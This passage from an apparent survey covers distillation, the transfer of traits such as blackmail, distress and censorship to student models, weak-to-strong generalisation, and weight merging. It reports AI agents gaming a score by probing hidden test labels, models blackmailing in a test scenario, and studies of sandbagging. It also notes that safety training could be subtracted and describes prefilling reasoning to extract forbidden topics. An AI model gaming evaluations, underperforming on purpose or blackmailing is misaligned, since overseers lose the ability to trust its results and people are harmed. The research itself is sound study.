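| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | 0.16 | Removed |
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | 0.80 | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | 0 | Absent |

Deletion removes the strongest evidence for the habit but adds none against it, so the student learns from Gemini's remaining answers, which also support the habit. For 734 prompts to account for 80% of the influence, each would need about 50 times as much as an ordinary prompt. That is possible if they closely resemble the test.

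The calculation assumes that Gemini's other answers suggest the habit, which is the puzzling part. Mild examples of the habit could explain this, as could the student's inference about what kind of assistant it is supposed to be. The team could not tell which explanation was right. For blackmail, the team suspects that Gemini readily plays any role it is given, and that a student that picks up this tendency treats the blackmail scenario as another role.

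The link between date-related prompts and date confusion is clearer than the link between role-play prompts and blackmail. None of the other replacements tested affected date confusion more than their size would predict, but nearly all of them affected blackmail, so role-play is only one of several routes to it. For example, blackmail rose when Gemini's answers were used for 89 prompts from a safety data set that Gemini or Olmo had refused, although these were less than 1% of all prompts.

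Agents show a similar pattern. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* trained models on synthetic records of agents at work, some containing harmful actions.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing the harmful actions left the models just as misaligned, while generating harmless records from the start reduced the misalignment.

Replacement requires the developer to know which prompts to change. Dates are an obvious place to look for the cause of date confusion, but few people would guess that role-play affects blackmail. The DeepMind researchers found the connection only after testing separate parts of Olmo's data and noticing that one part with a lot of role-play had a large effect.

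### Why distress behaved differently

Distress fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, but on Olmo's prompts the source of the answers made little difference. The cause therefore seems to be something specific to Gemini's SFT data. Those prompts might provoke frustrated answers that the student copies, or they might contain too little about how to respond to criticism. The team did not investigate further.

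Pretraining probably contributes too. After training on Olmo's data, the Gemini base model still showed clearly more distress than Olmo did.

### Doubts about subliminal learning

The DeepMind team doubts that subliminal learning explains the date confusion or blackmail, because the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different weights. Subliminal learning is weak at best between such models.

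This is good evidence against the mechanism behind the number lists. It doesn't rule out phantom transfer, which works between model families and may depend on hints that a filter misses. The two Gemini models may also have more in common than models from different companies, since one developer trained both.

The three habits also responded differently to the same changes. The team takes this as evidence against a single "Gemini-ness" that a student either absorbs or doesn't.

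### An open replication

Google doesn't release Gemini's base models, so outsiders can't rerun these experiments. Arthur Conmy, working independently, tried to reproduce the results with open models instead. He used 20,000 prompts with the same mix of subjects as Olmo's SFT data, and chose students and teachers from different model families to make subliminal learning unlikely. Generating the answers for his distress experiment cost about $3, and one training run cost about $30.

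In the distress experiment, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model unusually prone to distress, and the student was the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. Conmy had another model rate every training example for negative emotion and removed the roughly 1,000 that scored at least 1 out of 10. The student still averaged 0.68 on the distress test, more than a control student taught by Llama 3.1 70B. Its outbursts were much milder than Gemma's, and most of the increase came from replies rated 1 or 2.

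Conmy then tested some possible explanations. To catch mild examples the first filter had missed, he combined several rounds of rating and removed nearly twice as many answers. The average fell only to 0.63, a drop within the normal variation between training runs. He also removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but showed just as much distress, so it was not acting out what it had read about Gemma in pretraining. Longer replies, which give a model more chances to say something negative, did not explain the result either.

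The teacher clearly mattered in this experiment, which seems to conflict with the DeepMind result. One possible reason is that Gemma 3 has a much stronger habit than the teachers in the Gemini study. Another is that the Gemini base model already tended towards distress, which would leave less for a teacher to add.

For blackmail, Conmy's teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had already been trained as an assistant.

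| Nemotron student | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Before training on Gemma's answers | 4.7% |
| After training on all the answers | 25.8% |
| After training without the 844 role-play prompts | 26.2% |
| After training with Qwen's answers to those prompts | 8.7% |

The 844 prompts made up 4.2% of the data. Deleting them had no effect on the increase in blackmail, but having Qwen3.5-9B answer them removed about four-fifths of it. Qwen itself blackmailed in 2% of runs.

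Two smaller students rarely blackmailed. The Qwen base model did so in at most 1% of runs after training on Gemma's answers, although it could follow the scenario. In one run, it set the emails about the affair aside as personal. Llama-3.2-3B blackmailed in one run out of 30, but nearly half of its answers contained gibberish or stray formatting, so its result shows little about whether it had inherited a tendency to blackmail.

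Conmy tested 11 Google models for date confusion 64 times each, and none showed it. The models included Gemini 3 Flash, in which the DeepMind team had found the habit, so his test was probably too weak to detect it.

### Does political censorship pass on?

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* used 145 questions and found that Chinese models refuse political questions more often than other models, and answer them more briefly and less accurately. American companies that train on these models' answers therefore want to know whether their own models will inherit the censorship. Two tests in 2026 gave opposite results.

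Conmy's teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the treatment of the Uyghurs. He chose the base version of Llama-3.2-3B as the student because Qwen's base model already showed a good deal of censorship. A filter for material on sensitive Chinese subjects flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training examples. After training on the rest, the student denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1%.

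He then added 660 new prompts about China to the training data. When Qwen wrote the answers, the student denied 48% of the facts. When Gemma 3 answered honestly instead, the student denied about 5%. This resembles replacement in the Gemini study, except that here the honest answers were added without removing anything. The filter had removed only material about China, and early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may cause the transfer.

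The opposite result comes from CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds distilled models for financial firms. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning with help from DeepSeek V4 Flash. They tested it on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a sensitive Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair matched the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The difference within a pair shows whether a model avoids Chinese subjects in particular or difficult subjects in general.

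On the 76 pairs about core political subjects, the average scores were:

| Model | Chinese subjects | Matched subjects | Average gap within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| Trained on its own corrected answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| Trained with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The other 76 pairs covered politically significant economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan. Across all 152 pairs, DeepSeek's gap was 32 points, and the three versions of GPT-OSS had gaps between 2.6 and 3.9 points. The student taught by DeepSeek had the smallest gap.

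CTGT has a commercial interest in whether censorship transfers. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that financial firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones partly because they fear inherited censorship, though CTGT says the models it sells don't use Chinese models. The company has published its questions, scoring rules, code and models, so others can check the result. Semafor also notes that the study tested only one teacher-student pair and doesn't establish why the censorship didn't transfer.

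The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Conmy | CTGT |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama, 3 billion parameters, pretrained only | GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters, already an assistant |
| Training prompts | 20,000 on general subjects | A few hundred on finance |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Extra censorship of Chinese subjects |

The absence of Chinese subjects from CTGT's data can't by itself explain its result, because Conmy's data also contained almost none. The range of subjects may matter more. General prompts ask for opinions, explanations and history, and a teacher's answers to them show how it handles contested questions far more than its answers to a bond-pricing problem do. The amount of data may matter too, since Conmy used roughly 100 times as many examples. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) argues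 that hidden traits can become easier to detect as the number of separate examples grows.

The students' starting points also differed. A base model has no settled way of answering political questions, so Conmy's student learned one from Qwen's answers. GPT-OSS already had one, and training on a few hundred financial problems didn't change it. Earlier training as an assistant doesn't always prevent a student from inheriting habits, though, since Nemotron had such training and still picked up blackmail.

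CTGT's test is the more relevant one for a bank that wants a narrow financial model, but it offers little reassurance to a company that wants to train a general assistant on a Chinese model's answers. Training GPT-OSS on 20,000 of DeepSeek's answers to general prompts would help show which of these differences matters.

### The censorship of DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek trained its own students on about 800,000 examples covering many subjects, which makes them a larger test. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored but three American models answered. In 97% of cases R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused. The six students censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the same questions.

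This is surprising if broad data and an unformed student are enough to pass on censorship, because DeepSeek's distillation had both. The reason may be that most of the data predates R1's last round of reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened the censorship. DeepSeek-V3, which supplied some of the other examples, censored about 13% of the questions. The measure may also miss some censorship, because a student can deny a fact in the middle of a long, reasoned answer without refusing or reciting a stock reply.

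Naseh and colleagues also showed that a few direct examples can pass censorship on to a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples, plus a small number of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the student censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science scores barely fell. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal. The censorship also spread to other Chinese subjects, and the student skipped its reasoning more often on unrelated science questions.

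A second team found much more censorship in one of DeepSeek's students. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, started the model's reasoning with a sentence such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let it continue. They then made six requests about each listed topic, without the added sentence, and counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system, all of which Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered. It also refused some requests about workplace problems and academic dishonesty that Llama answered, so part of the difference was general caution.

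The two results are hard to reconcile. Rager and colleagues were searching for refusals, while Naseh and colleagues measured how common they were across questions drawn mostly from social media. That alone shouldn't turn frequent refusals about Taiwan into almost none, but a small difference in set-up might. When Naseh and colleagues made R1 begin its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", it answered 97.86% of the questions it had censored. The results could differ greatly if only one team's software started the student's reasoning in a similar way, but this is only a conjecture.

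A student that seems free of censorship may still have it. The American company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's Llama student to remove the censorship, and Rager and colleagues found that the full-precision version no longer refused to discuss the political topics. When the researchers stored its weights in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory, many refusals returned. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version but was serving the 8-bit one to customers, and corrected this in April 2025.

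## A strong model taught by a weak one

In most of the cases so far, the teacher was at least as capable as its student. People who train advanced AI models may have to teach students more capable than they are. Developers train today's assistants partly by having human raters compare answers, then making the kind the raters prefer more likely. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to judge reliably whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run.

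In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this problem with existing models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they replaced the human raters with a small language model and used its labels to train a much larger one. They hoped the student would do better than its teacher, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They were optimistic because the labels only have to draw out abilities the student already has. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably already represents, somewhere in its internal activity, whether the code does what the user wanted.

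### Three models and one score

For each task, the team trained three models:

1. The weak teacher is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on correct labels for half of the data. It then labels the other half.
2. The strong student is a large pretrained model, fine-tuned on the teacher's labels.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

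$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matched the ceiling would score 1. EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own experiments of this kind, points out that a student that copied its teacher exactly, including its mistakes, would score 0.

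PGR has two weaknesses. When the teacher's performance is close to the ceiling, small changes in the student's performance produce large changes in PGR. With a teacher at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, a one-point change in the student's performance changes PGR by 0.5. PGR also doesn't account for what the student could do before training, so a student with a high PGR may have learned nothing from the weak labels.

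### Language tasks, chess and chat

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language data sets, each reduced to a choice between two labels | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
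| Chess puzzles, finding the best first move | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling, predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, but the results were worst for reward modelling. That task is the closest to how developers train assistants, because a reward model supplies the scores for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The team concluded that this kind of training would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

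The chess results also show the second weakness of PGR. The models had seen chess games in pretraining, and some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

Results on chess puzzles improved when the team trained a series of models, each on labels from a slightly smaller one. This method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Fine-tuning the student first on the text of the conversations, without showing which answers people had preferred, raised PGR on reward modelling by 0.1 to 0.2.

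### How a student can be better than its labels

Suppose the right answer to a large group of similar questions is "yes", and the teacher mislabels a random 30% of them. If the student gives "yes" a probability of $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=0.7$. The student's top answer is then "yes" every time, so it is always right, although its teacher is right only 70% of the time. The errors cancel out because nothing in the questions predicts them.

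Suppose instead that the teacher mislabels the longest 30% of questions. Its accuracy is still 70%, but length predicts the errors. A student that learns to reverse its answer on long questions fits the labels perfectly, so it too is right only 70% of the time.

Burns and colleagues tested this contrast on science questions, using simple classifiers that took a language model's internal features as input. When the teacher used some of the features and the student used all of them, the student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly and was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the team replaced the teacher's errors with an equal number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third test, the team added random errors to the labels from a teacher with 300 features. The student roughly matched the teacher's original accuracy, so it had removed the random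 errors and kept the systematic ones.

However, a student learns a systematic error only if the error is easier to learn than the task, and pretraining makes the task easier. The team tested how clearly the models represented the right answers by using correct labels to train linear probes on their final activations. On average, a probe was right 72% of the time on the base model and 78% on the model fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations.

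Moniri and Hassani (2025) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In one of their models, the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and relies on its broader pretraining for hard features that the teacher can't capture. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows mathematically that the student improves at first, then stops at a level set by the noise in the teacher's labels.

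### Letting the student disagree

The students in the OpenAI experiments copied some of their teachers' errors. Their agreement with the teacher, the measure of fidelity used earlier, was often higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must give the same wrong answer as the teacher on at least 10%. Larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

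Longer training made the copying worse. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. It couldn't have memorised individual examples through repetition, so it was probably learning the pattern of the teacher's errors. Stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on language tasks. This helps diagnose the problem but isn't a usable method, because a developer with enough correct labels wouldn't need the weak teacher. Using agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop gave only about a third of the benefit on language tasks.

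The team's most successful remedy, the confidence loss, rewards the student for trusting its own answers. If $q$ is the teacher's probability for "yes", $p$ is the student's, and $\hat p$ is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1, the student trains towards the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,\hat p$$

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.7. The alternative is to mix the teacher's probability with the student's own prediction, here rounded to 0. With $\alpha=0.75$, the setting for the largest students, the target is $0.25\times0.7+0.75\times0=0.175$, so the student's answer stays "no". The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so that the student first learns the task from the teacher. The cut-off for rounding is set so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which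 suits balanced two-way choices but doesn't carry over easily to written answers.

With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly hurt smaller students. Students agreed with the teacher less often, mainly on questions the teacher got wrong. For the largest gaps in size, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added only about 0.05 to PGR, down from 0.15 without this loss. Copied errors therefore seem to explain much of the original shortfall on these tasks. But the loss also reinforces the student's own confident mistakes, so it should help only when the student is usually right in its disagreements with the teacher.

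### Why disagreement can measure the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least the amount that the two still disagree after training. Let $f$ be the true function, $w$ the teacher and $s$ the student, and write $\|a-b\|^2$ for the average squared difference between two functions. Then

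$$\|s-f\|^2\le\|w-f\|^2-\|s-w\|^2$$

The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Expanding the teacher's error gives

$$\|w-f\|^2=\|w-s\|^2+\|s-f\|^2+2\langle w-s,\,s-f\rangle$$

Training makes $s$ the function closest to the teacher among those the student can represent. If the student can also represent the truth $f$ and every blend of $s$ and $f$, then moving slightly from $s$ towards $f$ can't bring the student closer to the teacher. The last term therefore can't be negative, and dropping it gives the result.

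For example, suppose the teacher's squared error is 9, of which 4 comes from patterns the student can represent and 5 from patterns it can't. The student learns only the first part, so its own squared error is 4 and its squared disagreement with the teacher is 5.

The theorem assumes that:

- the task is to predict numbers, with squared error as the loss;
- the student can represent the true function exactly;
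- the student's possible functions form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is also possible, as when only the last layer of a network is trained;
- the student finds the best possible fit to unlimited weak labels.

Charikar and colleagues also give a version with error terms for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees limited data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the convexity condition and the need to represent the truth exactly. Disagreement with the teacher still isn't valuable in itself. A badly trained student also disagrees, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't the closest fit.

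Burns and colleagues warned that unlimited weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The theorem is compatible with this warning if the student can represent all of the teacher's errors, because their disagreement and the guaranteed gain then both shrink to zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses students that do best with an intermediate number of weak labels. It notes that Busbridge and colleagues saw the same pattern in real language models, where too many teacher-labelled examples removed the student's advantage.

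A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 6 when it can represent the larger part of the teacher's error and 3 when it can represent only the smaller part. It can exceed 5 because this student can't represent the truth exactly. They also prove that it isn't always possible to tell from unlabelled data which case applies. In another example, two situations look identical without correct labels, yet training on the same teacher lowers the error by 3 in one and raises it by 1 in the other.

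### Newer models and better methods

Plain weak-to-strong training still works poorly on human preferences. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to teach Qwen3-4B-Base to predict which chat answer people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23, not far above OpenAI's results for reward modelling.

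They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. In five days, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. One of their methods, which reached 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before training. It uses the teacher's confidence and the untrained student's prediction to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example.

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Some worked out individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Tests on other data are more informative. The best method also worked on checking maths and code. Another worked on maths but failed on code, where the untrained student's answers were much weaker. When the team applied the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system,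 performance improved by half a point, which could have been noise.

Another approach is to discard bad labels. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels that the teacher was most confident about, but this stopped helping once the labels were about 70% to 80% accurate. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether a label is correct. They trained it on one multiple-choice test with known answers and used it to select labels on five others. With OLMo2-1B as the teacher, at 43.1% accuracy, and OLMo2-13B as the student, the results were:

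| Student's training | Accuracy | PGR | Share of the improvement from correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 0.83 | 12% |
| Labels the teacher was confident about | 75.1% | 0.84 | 18% |
| Labels chosen by the trained filter | 80.9% | 0.99 | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 1.00 | 100% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the measure in the last column, and the PGR is calculated from their accuracies. Even without training, the student would have a PGR of 0.81 because it is already so much better than its teacher. Training on random weak labels gave it only an eighth of the possible improvement over its own starting point.

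The filter mattered less in contest maths. Training on answers from a teacher that solved only 4.3% of the problems raised Qwen3-8B's score from 18.9% to 26.0% without the filter and to 26.6% with it. Training on correct answers raised it to 27.4%. The filter also needs correct labels for a related task in the same format, and it worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. People who can't check a model's hardest work could train such a filter on easier work, but it might miss errors in the hard cases.

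Some methods still work less well when the student is much larger than the teacher. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), alignment improved more when teacher and student were close in size, as in OpenAI's chess experiments.

### Teachers that are wrong in a consistent way

A weak teacher can learn systematic errors from unbalanced data. If most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, it may rely on the background to tell the animals apart. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study this problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* In their theory, a student with enough labels from its teacher does better than the teacher if unusual photographs, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to beat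 the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. Giving the student a more balanced set of photographs therefore doesn't guarantee that it will beat its teacher.

Their experiments on image benchmarks supported the theory. They also found a remedy that doesn't require knowing which photographs are unusual. After the usual training, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, and this consistently improved results across ten pairs of models. Much like the confidence loss, the remedy relies on the student's confidence being a better guide than the teacher's labels.

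*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its mathematical framework, a base model trained briefly on biased labels doesn't learn the true function, and mixing two biased sources generally doesn't recover it either. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes from its error bounds that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train for too long.

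A student might also do badly on purpose. Burns and colleagues assume that base models won't deceive their trainers this way. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained models to underperform and another tried to detect them. Further training consistently brought out the hidden ability, but prompting was unreliable. Labels from a weak teacher would be a harder test, because a student that deliberately repeats the teacher's mistakes fits those labels perfectly. Its PGR would be 0, the same as for a student that had only learned to imitate the teacher.

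### Are human errors like a small model's?

The main objection to the approach is that people make different mistakes than small models do. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. GPT-4's pretraining gave it no similar practice at predicting a smaller model's errors. A superhuman student could therefore imitate its human teachers much more easily than these students could imitate their small-model teachers. Human errors can also be systematic. For example, the crowd workers who rated imitations of ChatGPT often missed false statements in confident, tidy answers.

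Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that their results may look too good as a result. To test an extreme case, they put the teacher's answer in every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so that the student could imitate its teacher just by reading it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This supports the objection, since even the confidence loss, the best method for language tasks, mostly failed once imitation was easy.

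People are also more likely to be wrong about hard problems than easy ones. In a related chess test, the team fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

A second objection is that the students had probably met many of the tasks in pretraining, in text written by people who could do them. Such text may not exist for abilities that no human has. The team responded with an experiment on image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for them with 56.6% accuracy. The stronger of two students reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. A student can therefore beat its teacher at a task that nobody has demonstrated to it, although people had defined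 all the categories these students had to learn.

More broadly, the team defends the set-up as a first approximation that researchers can improve by removing one difference at a time. As one check, they propose having people with a third-grader's knowledge supervise the strongest models to see whether the results look similar.

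## Combining the weights of several models

Merging calculates a new set of weights from those of two or more trained models with the same architecture. In the methods described so far, a student learned from its teacher's outputs, such as answers, scores or labels. Merging doesn't use these outputs. It needs no training data and can run on an ordinary processor.

By 2018, researchers had shown that averaging weights saved at different points in one training run can improve a model. Averaging also works across separate fine-tuning runs. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best version. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the versions instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, 72 times on ImageNet. A "uniform soup" averages the weights of all 72 versions. A "greedy soup" starts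 with the most accurate version, tries adding the others from most to least accurate, and keeps each one only if the averaged model's accuracy on held-out images doesn't fall.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on five sets of unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble (averaged predictions) | 81.19% | 50.77% |

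The greedy soup nearly matched the ensemble but costs no more to run than a single network.

### Why the models need a shared starting point

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. Suppose a network has two hidden units and computes $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$. Its incoming and outgoing weights are both $(1,-1)$. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so its incoming and outgoing weights are both $(-1,1)$. The networks behave identically, but their weights average to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

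Researchers measure this damage with the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines for two models with similar losses as

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of weights. The first term is the highest loss on the straight line between them.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured barriers using error rates. They made two copies of a network and trained them on the same data in different random orders. When they made the copies before any training, networks with weights between those of the two trained copies did no better than random guessing, for all but the smallest design. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 90% error, and a trained 20-layer network had about 8%, so the barrier was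 roughly 80 points. When the copies shared the first 3% of training, the barrier fell below two points. Copies of a 50-layer network on ImageNet needed to share the first 20%. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the pattern.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model end up in the same low-loss region, or basin, while models trained from random starting weights do not. Subliminal learning through number lists also worked best between models with the same starting weights.

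However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same weights can still fall into a few separate basins, which can correspond to different ways of generalising. A shared start is not always necessary. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) removed the barrier between some separately trained networks by reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's, which would also solve the problem in the two-unit example.

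### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Model soups combine versions trained for the same task. To combine different skills, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with the changes that fine-tuning makes. The task vector for task $t$ is $\tau_t=\theta_t-\theta_{\text{base}}$, and the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\sum_t\tau_t$$

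The developer chooses the scaling factor $\lambda$ using held-out data. With $n$ models and $\lambda=1/n$, the result is their plain average.

The team fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, such as recognising cars and traffic signs. Merging two of these specialists kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept 91.2%. One likely reason for the small loss is that most of the task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, so adding one barely moved the model along another.

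Task vectors can also help with a task that has no labelled data. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, the team took a vector learned from labelled Amazon reviews, added one learned from unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one learned from unlabelled Amazon text. A T5 language model's accuracy on Yelp rose from 92.3% to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% after training on Yelp labels.

Subtracting a task vector should weaken the behaviour learned in fine-tuning. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on toxic online comments, which raised its share of toxic outputs to 57%. They then subtracted that copy's task vector from the original model's weights and tested 1,000 outputs.

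| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise its loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so subtraction made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary language. Subtracting image tasks did more harm. It lowered the largest CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%, while cutting its average accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%.

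Subtraction worked less well on a larger language model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting a toxic task vector couldn't make Llama-2-7B much less toxic without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The vector also contains changes shared by many kinds of fine-tuning, and subtracting these changes damages other abilities. The researchers removed the parts that the toxic vector shared with seven unrelated models, including ones trained on physics books and novels. Subtracting what was left reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tests.

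*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists demographic biases and restricted knowledge among the other things that subtraction can weaken. The arithmetic is the same for any behaviour, so someone could presumably subtract safety training too.

### When the changes conflict

Two tasks may need opposite changes to the same weight. Suppose a base model has two weights, 1.0 and 2.0, and fine-tuning on tasks A and B changes them as follows:

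| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Change for task A | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Change for task B | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Plain average | +0.2 | +0.35 |
| TIES | +0.8 | +0.6 |

Averaging shrinks A's main change from 0.8 to 0.2, partly because B pulls the other way. It also shrinks B's main change, because A hardly needs the second weight. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) address both problems in *TIES-Merging*:

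1. **Trim.** Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero. In the example, suppose this removes only the +0.1.
2. **Elect a sign.** Add up the remaining changes to each weight and take the sign of the total. For the first weight, $0.8-0.4=+0.4$, so the sign is positive. It is also positive for the second weight.
3. **Average.** For each weight, average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign. This leaves +0.8 and +0.6.

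With $\lambda=1$, the merged weights are 1.8 and 2.6. Both tasks keep their largest change, but B loses its smaller one. Training on B had set the first weight to 0.6, and TIES leaves it 1.2 away from that value, twice as far as averaging does. The method therefore works best if B's smaller change mattered little.

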